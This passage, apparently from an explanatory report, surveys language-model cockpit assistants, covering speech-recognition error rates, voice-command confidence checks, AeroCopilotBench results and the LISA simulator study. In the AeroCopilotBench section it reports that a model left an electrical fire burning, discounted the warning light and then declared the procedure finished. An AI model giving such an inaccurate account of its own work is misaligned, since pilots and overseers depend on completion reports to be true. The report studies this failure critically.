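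This takes about 15 seconds. It identifies the fact most likely to change the decision and how the pilot can find it out. It also describes the wet runway as usable, whereas the tablet's red highlight made it look like a problem. With an hour left before landing, the extra 13 seconds make no difference.

Reading out the whole table would be a mistake even then. Ten airports with a dozen facts each, at one second per fact, would take two minutes, during which an aircraft flying at 450 knots would cover 15 nautical miles. The pilot would also have to pick out the one or two facts that mattered. In a fire, even 15 seconds of listening before turning might be too long, so the assistant should give the nearest usable runway first and the reasons once the aircraft was heading towards it.

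A short brief is therefore safest when the pilot already knows the background, as the pilots who had prepared for Casablanca did. Otherwise the assistant has to supply the few facts that could overturn its advice. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, who most wanted an explanation when a suggestion differed from what they expected. Explaining mainly the unexpected suggestions is a sensible way to save time, but it would not have helped with Hanover, which surprised nobody and is the usual alternative to Hamburg.

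The line about what the system has not checked is the hardest part of the better brief to automate. Designers can have the system list traffic as unchecked only if they have thought of traffic. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 per cent of them, and in more than 45 per cent of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the problem. An assistant could state its known gaps, but pilots would still have to look for others.

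### A co-pilot who has just lost the captain

None of these experiments tested a co-pilot who suddenly lost the captain and was then offered a choice of airports. NASA's crews had two healthy pilots. In the study by Watts and colleagues, the captain was flying and could describe the problem to the co-pilot. The pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues were alone from the start and only had to announce a decision, not fly the diversion. The pilots who flew with the automatic checklist were alone after a supposed incapacitation, but had no ranked options to consider.

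A captain's collapse would interrupt the co-pilot's thinking at least as much as an engine failure. The co-pilot would have to take control, keep the captain clear of the controls, call the cabin crew and declare an emergency before comparing runways. Continuous support might still help if the co-pilot had been using it during the flight. A pilot woken from rest under eMCO would not have seen it and would have to start from whatever the assistant provided.

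Researchers could test this with a captain who pretends to collapse without warning, as in the United Airlines trials of the 1970s. They could give some co-pilots the two-second brief and others the longer one, and leave an important fact, such as the traffic at Hanover, out of the ranking. They would need to record whether each co-pilot noticed the omission, how long the decision took, and how well the co-pilot flew while listening.

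## Language models as cockpit assistants

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. As a cockpit assistant, it could take a question in any wording and answer in plain sentences, unlike the systems in earlier experiments, which displayed ranked lists and highlighted tables. But in a 2026 test the best of 12 models completed only 73 per cent of simulated emergency procedures, and in a 2025 simulator study two pilots crashed after a language model gave them false advice about their flaps.

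### Recognising the words

An assistant that accepts spoken replies must first turn sound into text. Engineers usually measure its accuracy by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program replaced with wrong ones, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because added words count as errors.

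*Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling, 2025) reports tests of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on pilots speaking a mixture of German and English. The largest version had an error rate of 68 per cent, or 52 per cent when trivial errors such as "takeoff" for "take-off" were ignored. Further training on pilots' speech reduced the rate to 26 per cent, which the researchers still considered too high for reliable use.

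The error rate in a working cockpit could be higher. The recordings were all of middle-aged men and included interviews as well as simulator sessions. Before the extra training, Whisper's error rate was 24 per cent on the interviews and 65 per cent on landing briefings and checklists.

Error rates for air traffic radio are similar or somewhat better. *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that a small version of Whisper's error rate fell from 63 to 23 per cent after training on just over an hour of real radio speech. For controllers with Singaporean accents, *ASTRA* (2026) reports 26 per cent, or 23 per cent with its full recognition system. *ATCCaps* (2026) reports 15 and 20 per cent on two collections of recordings. Nareddy and colleagues cite a much lower figure of about 1 per cent, but it comes from simulated controller speech.

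A speech recogniser that got 26 per cent of words wrong at random would transcribe only about one in 20 ten-word instructions perfectly. Real errors tend to cluster, so more instructions would be transcribed perfectly, and many errors are harmless. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) reports that, in a test on 250 pilots' radio calls, software usually identified the speaker and the intention correctly despite a high word error rate. But *ATCCaps* found that the remaining errors were often in long call signs and place names, and a wrong place name could send an aircraft to the wrong airport.

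### Working out what the pilot means

In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) describe a way to choose a safe action when a spoken command is uncertain. They built the system for drones and tested it with synthetic voices, but a cockpit assistant would face many of the same problems.

A small language model turns each command into a short record containing one of 13 permitted actions, the drone it applies to, any details, and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then checks the record and rejects any action the drone cannot currently perform, such as landing when it is already on the ground. If the command could apply to several drones, the software prompts the user to choose one. Critical commands, such as aborting the mission, always need confirmation.

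For other commands, the next step depends on the confidence value. The software might, for example, act at 0.85 or above and ask for confirmation between 0.6 and 0.85. If the recogniser writes "drone too" and the model corrects it to "drone two", the model must lower its confidence by at least 0.1. A command that would have scored 0.9 then scores 0.8, and the operator has to confirm it.

Allowing for words that sound alike raised the share of commands with both the right action and the right drone from 42 to 63 per cent in noise, and from 51 to 70 per cent in clear audio. Three in ten were still wrong in clear audio, although the test was deliberately hard and some commands did not name a drone. The confidence value is also a weak safeguard because the language model produces it. If the speech recogniser transcribes "three" as "two", the result is a valid command that needs no correction,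 so the model does not lower the confidence value.

A pilot looking at a map of airports may just say "that one". To interpret this, an assistant needs a record of what was on the screen and which airport it last discussed with the pilot. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (2026) describes a study in which 21 people in a parked car talked to a navigation assistant about items on its display. The researchers saved the images given to the model as well as the words, because a transcript alone would not show what people were referring to. In flight, the order of a list of airports may also change while the pilot is speaking, so the assistant would need to use the version the pilot had just read.

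A cockpit assistant cannot reliably tell questions from orders by their grammar. "Can we make Berlin?" is a question about fuel, but "Can you set up Berlin?" is probably an order. Mistaking an order for a question causes a delay of a few seconds, but the opposite mistake could change the route. When in doubt, the assistant should answer without touching the controls.

Hesitation is harder for a machine to interpret. A human colleague can often see that a pilot is shocked and talk them through it. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers are investigating whether a machine could detect shock from facial temperature, gaze and speech patterns, but that the work is at a very early stage. Until these methods are reliable, an assistant should not treat silence as agreement. It could ask again and, after a second silence, alert the cabin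 crew or the resting pilot.

*AIRHILT* (2025) describes read-back as a standard step between pilots and controllers. Read-back from a cockpit assistant would let the pilot catch mistakes that the software has missed, but the assistant should read back the command it is about to carry out, not the pilot's words. If the pilot said "the second one" and the assistant repeated that phrase, it would sound right even if the assistant had selected the wrong airport.

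### AeroCopilotBench

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The model acted as pilot monitoring, reading instruments and operating switches, while an imaginary captain flew. The 73 tasks came from 12 procedures in the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The emergencies included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend.

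The model issued typed commands to read an instrument or set a switch. The simulation extinguished a fire only after the model had made all the necessary settings, not when the model declared it out. A run ended when the model reported that it had finished, or after 48 turns.

A run succeeded only if every required setting was correct at the end and the model had broken no safety rule. The tasks had 259 of these rules in total, including one against opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire was out and another against shutting down the working engine. A run failed even if the model undid the unsafe action, and the model received no notice that it had broken a rule.

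Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each task, making 2,628 runs in all.

| Model | Successful runs | Runs with no unsafe action | Tasks completed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 46.1% | 96.8% | 28.8% |
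| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 29.2% | 85.8% | 8.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.4% | 81.3% | 11.0% |
| Nex-N2-Pro | 21.0% | 77.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 18.7% | 84.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

The safety rules had little effect on the scores. Of the 1,604 failed runs, only 20 completed the procedure but broke a rule. In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the most important results, such as restarting the engine, but left other required steps undone. All unfinished steps count equally in the success rate, although some would matter much more than others in flight.

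Models were also inconsistent. The best one succeeded on only 39 of the 73 tasks in all three runs. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the same model had carried out in another run of the same task. One good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform the next time.

### Plausible reasons for wrong actions

Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by four models that showed their reasoning. Unexplained inconsistency was the most common problem, at 54 per cent. In another 39 per cent, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook.

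In one electrical fire on the Cessna, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery armed on the grounds that this was its normal setting. The handbook requires the battery to be off, and the fire kept burning because it was still armed. The warning stayed on, but the model's reasoning treated it as one that might stay lit until a reset. The model then opened the vents, restored the electrical power and reported that it had finished. Nine of the 12 models never completed an electrical-fire task.

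When an engine caught fire on the Piper, three of the four models closed its cowl flap, which controls cooling air, to starve the fire of oxygen. The procedure in the Piper's handbook is to open the flap. A pilot could easily accept the models' explanation, because it would make sense for many other fires.

These errors may be harder to eliminate than simple omissions. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 per cent of runs on the 20 tasks where several models gave the same kind of wrong reason. On 20 other tasks that were about as hard for the weakest models, it succeeded in 80 per cent. General knowledge of aviation was not enough to complete the tasks reliably. Six models answered 74 to 89 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly but completed only 12 to 59 per cent of their cockpit runs.

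### What AeroCopilotBench leaves out

The models had to work from memory, without a handbook or checklist. A real cockpit assistant would have these documents, which would probably prevent many of the reasoned errors. The documents might help less with the omissions, since the models often knew the missing steps.

The test involved no speech, noise or accents. The captain gave one written instruction and never replied, and the models had instructions not to ask the captain clarifying questions. A frightened or confused pilot might change an instruction halfway through or give one that made no sense. The simulation limited the number of turns but not the time taken, and Yuan and colleagues give no scores for human pilots. *AeroCopilotBench* therefore measures how well a model does some of a co-pilot's work, but not how well it would brief a co-pilot whose captain had just become incapacitated.

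### The LISA study

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had pilots use assistants, comparing LISA, a system that gives warnings without being asked, with a chatbot that responded only to questions. LISA uses fixed rules and machine learning to compare the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents and near misses. The chatbot was Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, connected to a library that included the aircraft's handbook. Pilots could type or speak to it.

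The 23 volunteers, most of them private pilots, flew alone on a desktop simulator. They were to take off from Telluride, a high airport in the Colorado mountains, in a fully loaded Beech G36, a light single-engine plane. The temperature was 39°C, and the thin, hot air greatly reduced the plane's ability to climb.

In the first scenario, the engine was producing too little power. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions a minute instead of at least 2,650, and the correct response was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots with the chatbot took off and crashed. Eighty per cent of those with LISA avoided the accident.

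In the second scenario, the engine worked normally, but the wind favoured a runway that sloped uphill towards a canyon. The flaps had to be up, although pilots of many training aircraft learn to extend them slightly for take-off. The pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36 per cent of the chatbot group.

Only two pilots used the chatbot in the second scenario. It gave both the wrong advice on the flaps, applying the usual rule for training aircraft to the G36, and both crashed. The chatbot's library included the handbook with the correct setting. Scientia's promotional article *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025) says this advice contributed to "several accidents", but the study reports two.

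Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences, even with so few pilots. But the comparison is less convincing as evidence about language models, because LISA spoke first, drew on accident reports and gave short warnings, and any of these could have made the difference. In the first scenario, a pilot who had not noticed the weak engine had no reason to ask about it. Reim describes this in *Can An AI Co-Pilot Prevent Accidents?* as the general problem that KMASS, a US military research programme that helped fund the LISA study, set out to solve.

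The study also had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused additional crashes. In the second scenario, five of the nine pilots who had the chatbot but ignored it crashed. The false advice made a dangerous situation worse for the two who asked the chatbot, but they might have crashed without it.

LISA's developers ran the study and based its scenarios on real accidents, the kind of event LISA was built to recognise. Robertson is president of Dynamic Object Language Labs, which developed LISA with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and plans to sell "First Officer" products based on it. The results are also hard to check in detail. Eleven of the 23 pilots used the chatbot, which leaves 12 for LISA, and 80 per cent of 12 is not a whole number. Arnold and colleagues left out pilots who declined to fly, which may explain the discrepancy. An independent trial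 with newer language models, airline crews and unfamiliar emergencies would be a fairer test.

### Trials in the air

Researchers at Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an assistant in flight. Twenty-four pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without (Beach, 2026, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). The assistant ran on an iPad and searched checklists and manuals for guidance on a fault. The researchers wanted to measure pilots' workload, decisions and diagnosis of confusing failures.

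The team was still analysing the results in January 2026, as FlightGlobal also reported. So far, the trial shows that pilots can use such an assistant in flight, but not whether it helps. Each pilot flew both with and without the assistant, so the analysis will have to separate its effect from that of practice. The team has since built a version that can speak and process images.

An earlier system from the same group, *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025), combined more information. It connected a language model to a flight simulator so that the model could use live flight data and weather as well as the aircraft's documents. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), a language model adjusts its guidance to measurements of the pilot's mental workload. One pilot said it gave the next step at the right time without irrelevant details. But the pilots used it while preparing for a flight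 in virtual reality, a much calmer situation than an emergency.

### Free conversation or checked procedures

Supporters of language models argue that pilots lose time searching through manuals, and that a program able to find the right page in seconds would help. A model can also answer follow-up questions, and the pilot can tell it something the sensors have missed, which is not possible with an ordinary warning system. On Qantas flight 32 in 2010, an engine explosion damaged an Airbus A380's wings and wiring, and the crew had to ignore some of the automatic advice, including advice to transfer fuel into damaged tanks. The crew could have told a language model that a tank was leaking, but the model would still have received the same faulty sensor readings and could have given equally bad advice if it relied on them.

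The main objection is that a false answer sounds as fluent as a true one. The usual remedy is to make the model answer from approved documents, as the Stanford assistant does. This is not enough, because the chatbot in the LISA study had the right handbook and still gave the wrong flap setting. A stricter design would show the pilot the exact passage, with the aircraft type and conditions it covers, and give no advice if it found no passage that applied. Reading the passage would take the pilot time but make an invented answer easier to spot.

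Inconsistent output is easier to deal with. Ordinary software could hold the checklist and mark each step as done only when the aircraft's data confirmed it, while the language model found the right checklist and explained it. This would catch many of the omissions in *AeroCopilotBench*. It would not help if the model chose the wrong checklist, or if no checklist fitted the emergency, which is when a pilot might most want to talk the problem through.

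Certification remains unsettled, and EASA's proposals covering language models had not been finalised by September 2026. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of China Southern Airlines and its technology subsidiary, lists false output, delay and the need for powerful computers among the obstacles. It proposes doing much of the processing in data centres on the ground, so an assistant built this way would lose part of its ability if the data link failed. It also describes statistical methods that can limit the rate of false outputs, but these limits generally hold only for situations similar to the test data, and data on rare emergencies are scarce.

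Manufacturers could avoid part of the problem by certifying the software around the model. In the design by Ameri and colleagues, the language model can only choose from a fixed list of commands, which conventional software then accepts or rejects. Engineers could test every command on the list in advance. But these limits don't cover the advice the model gives the pilot. The chatbot in the LISA study had no control over the aircraft, but its false advice did harm because the pilots followed it.
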